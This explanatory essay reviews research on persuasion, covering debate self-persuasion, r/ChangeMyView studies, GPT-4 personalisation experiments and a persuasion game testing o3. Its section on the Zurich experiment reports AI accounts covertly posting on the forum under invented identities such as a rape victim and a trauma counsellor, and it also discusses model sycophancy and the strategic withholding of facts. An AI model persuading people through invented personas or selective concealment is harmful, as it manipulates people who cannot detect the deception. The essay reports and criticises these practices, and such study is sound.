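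At the online tournaments, the number of arguments debaters could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 over the hour, so they had not simply ignored their opponents. Their own politics also seemed to affect their factual beliefs less after the debate. Beforehand, debaters whose politics fitted the motion held factual beliefs 4.6 points more favourable to it than other debaters did, and afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Given the standard errors, this drop could be due to chance, but Schwardmann and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. All the debaters had spent the hour defending their assigned side, which for many meant arguing against their own politics.

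Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed less than half as much self-persuasion as the others on factual beliefs, but just as much on confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. The adjudicators, most of whom know debating well, predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly and overestimated the gap in factual beliefs by about a third, so the bias evidently persists even though the debating community knows about it.

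### Convincing oneself in order to convince others

The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers theorize that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at persuading others. A speaker who privately doubts the case may reveal that doubt through nervousness or hesitation. The Imperfect Cognitions blog post *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes laboratory evidence for this theory. People became more confident that they had done well on an intellectual test after learning that they could earn money by persuading others of it. Raising people's confidence also made them more persuasive, both in what they said and in how they behaved.

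The evidence from the tournaments is weaker. Debaters whose beliefs already favored their side before they learned which side they would argue received slightly higher marks, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The other explanation is that self-persuasion is a side effect of preparing a case. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and then seem to have judged the motion by the arguments they had in mind, without correcting for their mostly one-sided search. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this search accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs, 44% of the effect on confidence and 58% of the small effect on donations. Their experiment could not show whether debaters fail to correct for the search by mistake or because they would rather believe in their side.

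On either explanation, people's reasons for their views come partly from their need to argue. A resident may have joined a campaign to close the high street to cars because a friend ran it, and only come to find the argument about fumes convincing after a month of repeating it. This complicates Noggle's account of manipulation, in which a manipulator tries to get someone to do what the manipulator regards as a mistake. If a speaker picks an argument for its effect and comes to believe it by repeating it, they no longer fit that description, even though the argument is no better. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain why financial advisers put their own money into the underperforming funds they earn commissions for selling.

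### Lazy speakers and critical listeners

In 2011 the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber proposed in *Why do humans reason?* that the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments. If reasoning evolved for this purpose, we would expect people to look mainly for evidence that they are right, as a speaker trying to win would. That habit, like people's poor reasoning in laboratory tests, is puzzling under the usual view that reasoning evolved to help individuals reach better beliefs and decisions.

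Mercier and Sperber's theory starts from the problem that people can gain by misleading each other. Listeners therefore have to be wary, and they reject many true claims along with false ones. When listeners won't take a speaker's word for something, the speaker can argue from what they already believe. Locke described this kind of argument, and Mercier and Sperber treat it as the basic form. It works only if listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones. The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased and undemanding when they produce arguments, but careful when they evaluate arguments from people who disagree with them.

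Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people evaluate their own arguments without knowing it. In the first experiment, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems and explained their answers. They then saw each problem again with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their own answer. On one problem, the researchers misinformed them about their earlier answer and presented their real answer and explanation as someone else's. About half noticed the switch. Of those who did not, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

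A second experiment with 174 people gave nearly the same result: 58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones. It also showed that people had scrutinised their arguments little when they produced them. Participants first gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change it. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

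The 56% figure is weaker evidence of judgement than it looks, because anyone who stubbornly kept the answer they believed was theirs would also have rejected the argument. Listeners rejected arguments for wrong answers more often than arguments for right ones, which is better evidence, but they still rejected about four in ten of the arguments for right answers and accepted about a third of those for wrong ones. Because the swap always paired a right answer with a wrong one, some people may have recognised the right answer without learning anything from the argument. People who had answered correctly were also more likely to notice the trick and drop out of the analysis. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover article about the study, raises the possibility that some of those who remained were not paying much attention.

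Trouche and colleagues argue that it can be sensible for a speaker to be lazy. Finding the best argument for a particular listener takes effort, and in conversation the listener usually helps by objecting. The speaker can start with whatever comes to mind and improve it in response to objections. This may help explain why so few of Feinberg and Willer's participants appealed to the other side's values when writing to strangers who could not reply.

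Mercier and Sperber (2019) also use the theory to predict that people will put less effort into understanding an argument from a speaker they distrust, but that distrust will not change their verdict once they have understood it, just as a mathematical proof is equally good whoever presents it. They report an experiment in which people rated equally strong arguments much the same whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. This should hold best for arguments that listeners can check for themselves. When an argument rests on a statistic they can't verify, their judgment has to depend more on whether they trust the speaker.

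The main objection to the theory is that listeners often seem to judge opposing arguments badly. Schwardmann and colleagues cite laboratory studies from 1979 and 2006, and a 2018 experiment on Twitter, in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's existing ones. Their own debaters heard the other side's case for an hour and barely changed their views. Mercier and Sperber can reply that these people were acting as speakers, since people who expect to defend an opinion look for flaws in whatever threatens it. This reply is reasonable and fits the debaters well, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because good judgement can be counted as evaluation and bad judgement as preparation for argument. Testing the theory requires an independent way to tell which of the two a listener is doing. Exposure to opposing views also doesn't always harden people, as a 2021 experiment found that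 seeing news from the other side online reduced their hostility towards that side.

### Listeners who ask to be persuaded

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to change their mind. Posters who do change their view reply with the Greek letter delta and explain why. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 20,000 of these discussions from 2013 to 2015 in *Winning Arguments*. Where challengers had written at least ten replies, about 30% of posters changed their view. Other researchers later secretly tested AI-written comments on the forum.

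Challengers who arrived early did better. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth, and the advantage held for people using the forum for the first time. Challengers who had some back-and-forth with the poster succeeded more often than those who replied only once. But among those who replied five times, only about one in 3,000 succeeded, and none of the 129 who replied six or more times did. A poster who finds the second reply convincing has little reason to continue, so the longest exchanges are mostly with people whom the earlier replies failed to convince, and their low success rate doesn't mean that persistence puts people off.

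The chance that somebody would succeed also rose with the number of challengers, up to a point. To test whether the number of people or the variety of their arguments mattered, Tan and colleagues compared individual threads, in which everyone tends to discuss the same argument. Challengers succeeded more often in threads with one challenger than in threads of the same length with several. Variety therefore seems to matter more than numbers, as one would expect if repeating a point adds little.

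To study wording, the researchers paired each successful line of argument with an unsuccessful one that answered the same post in similar words. Successful replies tended to be longer and calmer and to contain more links and examples. They shared more function words, such as "the" and "of", with the original post but fewer content words, which suggests that they brought in something new. Length alone identified the winning first reply in about 60% of pairs, and measures of shared vocabulary raised this to about 65%. When the researchers cut both replies to the same length, shared vocabulary still identified the winner in about 64% of pairs.

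Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these features caused the success. Someone who knows the subject will probably write more, link to more sources and raise points the poster had not considered, and that knowledge may be what persuades the poster. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a new argument persuades people more than a familiar one, which might also explain moral reframing.

It was much harder to tell from a post whether its writer would change their mind. People who tried to pick the more persuadable of two posters did no better than chance, and a statistical model did only slightly better. Posters who wrote "I" were somewhat more open to change than those who wrote "we". Challengers didn't seem to improve much with practice. Those who challenged at least 16 posts succeeded about as often in their early attempts as in their later ones, though they may have chosen harder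 cases over time.

### Do language models find the same replies convincing?

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares human and model judgements using the same forum data. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies, in which one reply had earned a delta and the other had not. Eight language models saw each reply separately, played the original poster, and decided whether the reply had changed their view.

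The models agreed with the posters only slightly more often than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since exactly half the replies had succeeded, a kappa of 0.178 means that the best model was right 59% of the time. GPT-5.5 is much more capable than GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old, so its higher score gives some reason to expect newer models to do better.

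The models agreed with each other more than with the posters, and different features swayed them. This is stronger evidence that models judge arguments differently from humans than the low scores alone. Each delta records one person's reaction, and the models could not see that person's history or interests. A second human playing the poster might have scored no better, but Chen and colleagues did not ask other humans to make the same predictions.

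Long replies and replies with links tended to persuade both humans and models. Humans were more likely to change their view when a reply brought in new content (odds ratio 1.15), while models were less likely to (0.91) and were more often persuaded by replies that stayed close to the original post. Humans were also more likely to be persuaded by confident wording, which made no detectable difference to the models. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of the humans who received them but 24% of the models on average, although only about 60 of the 6,032 replies did so.

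The models' judgements also depended on whether they were told to play the poster or to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. All eight were more doubtful that a reply would succeed when they were observers. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite wrongly accepted an unsuccessful reply in 38% of its judgements when playing the poster and in 9% as an observer. Chen and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is talking to them.

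These differences matter to any persuader who tests arguments on a model instead of the real audience. A campaign that used these eight models would tend to discard some of the fresh points that work best on people. Its forecast would also depend on whether it asked the models to act as listeners or to predict how listeners would react.

### Live audiences and television viewers

In an Oxford-style debate, the speakers try to win over an audience, which votes before and after the debate. The side that gains more support wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) studied 108 such debates that the series Intelligence Squared held in the United States between 2006 and 2015.

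The researchers tracked words as a rough sign of ideas. A team's talking points were the words that most distinguished its opening statements from its opponents'. Discussion points were words that one side first used in the open discussion and the other side then used at least twice. There were about ten per debate. Winning teams took up more of their opponents' discussion points than losing teams did. In a sample checked by hand, 26 of the 33 clear cases were attempts to rebut the point. In a debate on whether millennials "don't stand a chance", one side argued that millennials had an advantage as digital natives. The other side, which won, replied that members of Generation X had founded all the companies that made millennials digital natives.

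Measures of this kind predicted the winner 63 to 65% of the time, compared with 60% for the audience's laughter and applause. Only 105 debates had a winner, so each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, and the measures may predict no better than laughter and applause. They also don't show that rebuttal wins debates, because a team with the stronger case would also find it easier to answer its opponents. But the result fits what Walton's theory of persuasion dialogue would suggest about debates in front of a third party. The audience has just heard the opponent's point, and a speaker who returns to their own prepared case leaves it unanswered.

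Televised election debates seem to change very little. *How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2023) combined surveys from 62 elections in ten countries that asked people how they intended to vote and, after the election, how they had voted. Sixty days before an election, 71% stated an intention that matched their eventual vote, and by the last day 88% did. If a debate led people to decide how to vote, this share should jump just after it, even if the debate pushed different voters in opposite directions.

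Across 56 debates in seven countries, Le Pennec and Pons found no such jump. Their estimates rule out an average effect of more than half a percentage point, or about 3% of the change over the last two months of the campaign. They also found no effect among people who said they had watched, in close races, or for the first debate of a campaign. Over those two months, voters changed their views of the candidates and of which issues mattered most, but their policy preferences stayed much the same. The researchers infer that the media and conversations with other people have more influence than the candidates' own appearances.

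### Why the audience makes such a difference

Part of the explanation is that the studies define success differently. A poster can award a delta immediately, even for a partial change of mind. An Oxford-style audience votes within minutes, and someone who arrived undecided can join a side without giving up an earlier view. The election surveys measured success by a choice of candidate that lasted until polling day. A debate could raise many viewers' opinion of a candidate by a few points but change few votes, because most voters are not close to switching. The effect can also fade. Le Pennec and Pons cite a laboratory study in which 145 people changed their ratings of the candidates considerably straight after watching a 2004 American presidential debate. Their own surveys detected no effect one to three days after a debate.

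Posters on r/ChangeMyView also make the persuader's job easier. They ask for objections and write down their reasons, so the persuader can argue from the poster's beliefs without guessing them. Debaters in a hall can at least respond to the points the audience has just heard. A candidate on television addresses millions of people who have different reasons for their votes, many of whom chose a party long ago.

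How persuasive a speaker is also depends on whether anyone argues back. On the forum, the challengers all argue against the poster's view and nobody has to argue for it. In a debate the other side answers at once, and two equally good speakers may leave a listener's view unchanged, even if either would have been convincing alone. The election surveys can detect voters moving in opposite directions, but not two arguments cancelling out in one voter's mind. Chatbot experiments in which an AI argues for one side, such as those of Akbulut and colleagues, also lack an opposing speaker, so their results probably overstate how persuasive the same chatbot could be in a campaign where opponents reply.

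Voters in a presidential race have heard most of the arguments before the debate begins. Le Pennec and Pons point to experiments in poorer democracies, where people watched or listened to debates between parliamentary candidates on smartphones, at public gatherings or on the radio. Those debates substantially affected votes, perhaps because political information there was scarce and much of what the candidates said was new.

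## GPT-4 in debates where it knew its opponent's personal details

Unlike posters on r/ChangeMyView, most voters do not write out the reasons for their views where a persuader can read them. A political campaign may know only their age, address and party. In 2023 and 2024, several research teams tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, could use facts like these to be more persuasive. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, so the results show what early chatbots could do rather than current ones.

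### Ten-minute debates with a person or GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and held 600 debates. Participants first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then paired each participant at random with GPT-4 or another participant and gave the pair one of 30 topics to debate, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms.

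Participants rated their agreement with the motion from 1 to 5 before learning which side they had been randomly assigned to argue. They had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent and three to conclude, and then rated their agreement again. In half of the debates, the opponent, whether human or GPT-4, could see the participant's survey answers. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these answers "astutely" to make its arguments more persuasive to that person.

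The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data. It shows the change in the odds that a participant would finish the debate agreeing more with the opponent's side.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

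An 81% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance to 64%, and a 22% increase raises it to 55%. Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly outperformed humans. In a simpler analysis, its advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a 0–100 scale (confidence interval 3 to 15). On the motions people felt most strongly about, the advantage was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

These figures compare GPT-4 with human opponents, not with a control group, so they don't show how far GPT-4 moved anyone. With every other kind of opponent, participants tended to move towards the side they were assigned to argue. Salvi and colleagues call this a backfire reaction, but it could also be the self-persuasion that Schwardmann and colleagues found at debating tournaments. Participants had spent ten minutes arguing that side, and an opponent had to overcome the effect of this before the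 ratings would show any persuasion.

The human debaters were ordinary people typing quickly for about €2.50 each. Those given personal data had to read it and decide how to use it in the same few minutes, so the study is weak evidence of what a professional campaigner could do with a voter's file. Being assigned a side does not seem to have hindered the humans much. When Salvi and colleagues counted only human debaters whose assigned side matched their existing opinion, GPT-4 with personal data still did better, although the interval was very wide (+6% to +367%).

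About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. Participants who believed they were facing an AI agreed with their opponent more, perhaps because conceding to a machine is less embarrassing or because good arguments made them suspect their opponent was an AI. Adjusting for these beliefs reduced GPT-4's advantage when it had personal data only slightly, to 70%.

### A correction to the claim about personal data

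Personal data may have made GPT-4 more persuasive, but the evidence is inconclusive. The table shows that GPT-4 beat humans with the data and not without it, but the two results have wide, overlapping intervals, and only a direct comparison can show whether they differ. The original article reported a difference, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected a calculation error behind that figure in *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised the odds by 49%, with an interval of −3% to +128% and a p-value of 0.07. They now advise caution about crediting the advantage entirely to personalisation.

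The best guess from this experiment is still that personal data helped, but only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the data could have more than doubled GPT-4's odds of persuading someone or had no effect. Other researchers have treated the finding as much firmer. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive, and describes the 81% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, when it is the gain over a human without personal data.

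### Larger tests with written messages and chats

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a much larger test with 8,587 Americans. Microtargeting means fitting campaign messages to individuals or small groups. Participants reported ten facts about themselves, including religion, occupation and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had written on the spot. Some messages used between one and nine of the reader's real details, some used false details and some used none. A control group read no message.

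The table shows the persuasive effect of each kind of message in percentage points.

| Issue | No details | Correct details | False details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, messages that used correct details did slightly worse than generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The p-value of 0.23 implies that correct details added about one point at most. Generic messages were clearly better on China and NATO. Giving GPT-4 more facts did not clearly help either, as each extra fact added an estimated 0.13 points.

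Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also tested conversations. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on the role of teachers' political views in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in one of four ways:

- a single generic message;
- a single message fitted to the participant's background and views;
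- a six-turn chat in which GPT-4 argued directly for its position;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling, in which GPT-4 asked questions to help participants find their own reasons to change their mind.

The active control groups read a message or had a chat about board games. The persuasive effects were about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither the tailored message nor the chats clearly beat the generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points. The motivational interview was often the least persuasive method and had no clear effect on immigration.

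The motivational interview in that last result is an extreme way of arguing from the audience's beliefs. Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 not to introduce any arguments of its own and to work only with what the participant already thought and had experienced. If people are persuaded mainly by points they had not considered, as the evidence from r/ChangeMyView suggests, this method prevents a well-informed chatbot from offering what would persuade them most.

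### Why the results might differ

The experiments may not disagree. If personal data adds only one or two points on a 0–100 scale, Salvi and colleagues could not have detected it. Their estimate of GPT-4's advantage over humans had a margin of error of about six points, and they had even fewer people for comparing the two versions of GPT-4. Small studies also tend to overstate the effects they do find. A gain that small would fit with *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which found only a small effect of personalisation among nearly 77,000 people.

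Demographic facts may be a poor guide to what will persuade someone. In Reinero and colleagues' experiments, for example, people's party was a poor guide to their top moral value. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may also have stereotyped its readers, because training a model on human ratings can push it towards the most common opinion in each group.

Psychological facts might work better. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that AI-written political ads were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that warnings did not remove this advantage. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered critics who thought the facts they had used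 were too simple. They replied that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain these facts, unlike personality scores. The simplicity of the data cannot explain why Salvi and colleagues found a larger gain, since they gave GPT-4 only six facts.

The tailoring may also have been too weak. Hackenburg and Margetts used a single prompt and told GPT-4 not to mention the reader's details, so that the tailoring would not be obvious. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only about four points more likely than readers of generic ones to say the message would best persuade someone somewhat like themselves. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar instruction, then had another model summarise the main argument of every message. The summaries showed that the tailored and generic messages made largely the same arguments in different words. Their experiment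 is therefore a better test of rewording an argument for a listener than of choosing a different one.

Salvi and colleagues suspect that personal data helped GPT-4 by changing which issues it raised, since the data made no measurable difference to its style, which was analytical and factual either way. The choice of arguments would have been unusually important in these debates because they had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. A 200-word message has room for several arguments, some of which will probably suit any reader. In the earlier high street example, too, knowing the listener mattered most when the speaker had time for only two arguments.

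A debate could also differ in effect from a written message because a debater can respond to what the other person says. But Argyle and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the participant's background in both kinds of chat, and these chats were no more persuasive than one generic message. They did not test a chat without personal data, so they could not measure what the data added.

### Newer tests of personalisation

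The evidence on personalisation remained mixed in 2026. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals written by people and by language models. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in its second study but not in its first, and appeals fitted to the wrong kind of person did worst in both. Hackenburg and Margetts had also found that false details roughly halved a message's effect, and Reinero and colleagues found that appeals to the wrong value could backfire. Personalisation therefore seems to do harm more reliably when it is wrong than it helps when it is right, so a persuader with poor data has a reason to use generic appeals.

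*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that replies to harmful speech online can work better when they fit their context. But *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) notes that large studies have found little benefit from microtargeting over strong generic prompts.

A chatbot that remembers its users could learn far more about them than a six-question survey could. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a language model for advice every day for five days. For some, the model drew on their earlier conversations or on a survey they had completed. Several changes in how people dealt with the model came mainly from repeated use, but personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The study was about people's relationships with an assistant, not about winning arguments.

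This evidence does not show whether the strongest current models gain more from personal data than GPT-4 did. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, notes that persuasion studies lag well behind the models and until June 2026 had covered only models from 2024 and 2025. A more capable model might infer more from the same six facts, but its generic arguments might also be so good that personal data adds less.

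### The secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion outside the laboratory by posting on r/ChangeMyView without telling its users. From November 2024 to March 2025, their semi-automated accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The team's unpublished abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of comment, which they assigned to posts at random:

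- **Generic.** The models saw only the post.
- **Personalised.** The models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-styled.** The researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the AI wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose one of them in a knockout tournament. The generic and personalised comments came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

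| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-styled AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Personalisation again made little difference. Personalised and generic comments differed by about one point, with a margin of error of roughly eight points if the groups were of similar size. Imitating the forum's successful comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive, though this version also used one model instead of three.

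The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers, who had checked every comment for harm, apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify it and disclosure would have made the study impossible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

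The university formally warned the principal investigator but at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer then said the company was considering legal action, and that the university said the results would not be published.

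Ethics aside, the reported success rates call for caution because the researchers left out every post that its writer or a moderator later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. People whose posts stayed up may differ from those whose posts were deleted. A cruder count from The Decoder gives 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. It includes more than one comment on some posts, so it isn't directly comparable with the abstract's figures, but it suggests that the accounts earned deltas fairly often.

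The comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison between the three kinds of AI comment, because human comments were not randomly assigned. People on the forum choose which posts to answer and often put little effort into their replies, while the AI submitted only the best of 16 attempts and skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The AI's comments also usually appeared within minutes, and early replies do better on the forum, although the researchers say their results held after adjusting for timing.

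The invented identities make it even harder to tell what persuaded people. A reader who believes a comment was written by a survivor of sexual assault has reason to give that personal testimony weight, but would stop giving it weight on learning that a machine made the story up. This is manipulation by any of the definitions discussed earlier, and the abstract does not separate the comments that relied on it from the rest.

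Linch argues that the lying makes the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie. He sees the experiment as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do. In OpenAI's test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies from the forum, whereas the Zurich accounts reached about the 98th percentile of users. But contractors' ratings and deltas measure different things, and the Zurich team used several models and picked the best of many drafts. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a later field experiment that points the other way. The results may differ partly because posters on r/ChangeMyView have asked to be persuaded.

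### Telling the other side that you understand

A persuader can also signal an interest in the listener without knowing anything about them. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) studied whether language models do this without being asked. They tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which were small or outdated even by 2024 standards. They gave the models thousands of old r/ChangeMyView posts on social and political subjects and told each model that it had one chance to change the poster's view. They then used automatic classifiers to detect nine social signals in the replies, such as sharing knowledge, offering support and expressing trust in the other person.

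Nearly every AI reply expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase like "I understand your perspective", but trust was one of the rarest signals in human comments that had earned a delta. Those comments stood out for conveying knowledge and pointing to similarities with the poster, which the AI replies did less often.

Dönmez and Falenska also showed paid raters 100 pairs of replies, each with one human comment that had changed the poster's view and one reply by GPT-3.5. The raters thought the AI reply more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases. However, the posters never saw the AI replies, so the raters could only guess how the posters would react, and may have preferred replies that were pleasant to read. The raters' preference was much the same whether the AI reply offered both knowledge and trust or only trust.

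The phrase is also poor evidence that a model understands anyone, because a model that uses it with almost every poster, whatever they have written, has not adapted to the listener. To test for theory of mind, researchers need a task in which the right response depends on what a particular listener knows and wants.

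## A persuasion game that tests whether the persuader models the listener

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with stories. In the best-known one, Sally puts her marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the person taking the test has to say where she will look for it. Language models can often answer such questions, but anyone who had learned that people look for things where they left them could do the same. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a persuasion game instead. To win it reliably, a persuader has to find out what the listener knows and wants, and work out which facts would change the listener's choice. The researchers call this ability planning theory of mind.

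### How the game works

The persuader and the listener discuss three proposals. Each proposal may raise, lower or leave unchanged each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, while the listener knows only five. The persuader wants the listener to choose a particular proposal.

The table shows a game with payoffs that fit the paper's example. The listener likes safety, speed and trust equally, so a proposal gains a point for each one it raises and loses a point for each it lowers. Asterisks mark the facts the listener doesn't know.

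| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Total at the start | Total after two facts | Total after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the persuader's choice) | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1* | +1* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1* | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The listener ignores unknown facts, so it starts out preferring C. A persuader who reveals everything loses, because B then wins with two points. To win, the persuader must reveal that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe, and say nothing about B. Neither fact is enough alone, because revealing only the one about A ties A with C, and revealing only the one about C leaves all three proposals on zero. A strictly rational listener in this game keeps its original choice in a tie.

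The winning persuader has said nothing false, and A is better than C for this listener, but the listener never learns that B is better than both. Economists call such problems Bayesian persuasion, and *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) explains why persuaders in this theory often do better with partial transparency than with full disclosure. The listener in that theory knows that the persuader is choosing what to show and allows for it, whereas the bot in Moore and colleagues' game accepts every message as true and doesn't account for what the persuader has left out.

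In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the listener knows and values. In the other, this information is hidden, and the persuader has to ask for it or infer it. A listener who disliked fast development would need to hear different facts than one who didn't, so no fixed script works.

Revealing facts at random rarely works either. Two of the nine facts must come out, two must not, and five make no difference. If a persuader picks *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

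(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that the picks then include both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six picks.

### Three kinds of listener

Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering. In the first experiment, the listener was a bot that always chose the proposal with the most points. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The human results came from 124 people who had taken part in an earlier version of the study.

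In the second experiment, 152 people took part as persuaders or listeners. The researchers assigned the listeners values to role-play, and listeners could earn a dollar for choosing the best proposal under those values. In the third experiment, with 79 people, listeners kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. A persuader could then also win by changing what the listener cared about.

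The table shows how often the listener ended up choosing the persuader's proposal, with the number of games in brackets.

| Listener | Listener's knowledge and values | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 29% (202) | 6% (about 200) |
| Bot | Shown | 22% (199) | 65% (about 200) |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 34% (44) | 51% (43) |
| Person playing a role | Shown | 35% (62) | 66% (35) |
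| Person with own values | Hidden | 37% (57) | 43% (23) |
| Person with own values | Shown | 54% (48) | 94% (18) |

With the bot as listener, o3 did far better than humans when it could see the bot's values, but no better than chance when it could not. With people as listeners, o3 had a higher success rate than human persuaders in all four comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant only when o3 could see the listener's values. The results with hidden values therefore show that o3 matched humans, but not clearly that it outperformed them.

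The samples with human listeners are small because Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the listener's choice before the conversation did not fit the listener's values. That removed half of the completed role-play games and 61% of those in the third experiment. The 94% figure is 17 games out of 18. When the researchers put the excluded games back, o3 still beat humans with the values shown. In the third experiment, it also beat them with the values hidden.

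The human result against the bot is an average over players who ranged from winning every game they played to never winning. People did no better when they could see the bot's values, which suggests that many of them struggled to work out which facts to reveal. By contrast, o3 was good at this arithmetic but bad at getting the information it needed.

In one published game, for example, o3 opened by praising proposal A because it would speed up development and increase public trust, and repeated the point twice. It didn't ask whether the bot liked those things until its fourth message, and the bot replied that it disliked both. In the hidden version, o3 asked the bot about its knowledge or values an average of 4.7 times per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while humans asked 6.1 times and revealed 2.5.

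### Persuading people without asking them anything

In the role-play games with human listeners and hidden values, o3 asked about the listener's knowledge or values even less often, only 0.4 times per game, but still won half of the games. Human persuaders also asked less often than with the bot, 1.6 times per game. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuading people does not require planning around their mental states, though people can plan this way when a bot can't be persuaded otherwise.

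One objection is that people volunteer information the bot would have kept to itself. For example, a listener who asks which option is best for the environment reveals a value. If such hints fully explained the persuaders' success with people, persuaders would have used them to choose the right facts, and those facts would have convinced the bot too. The researchers therefore calculated what the bot would have chosen after each conversation. In the role-play games with hidden values, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a human.

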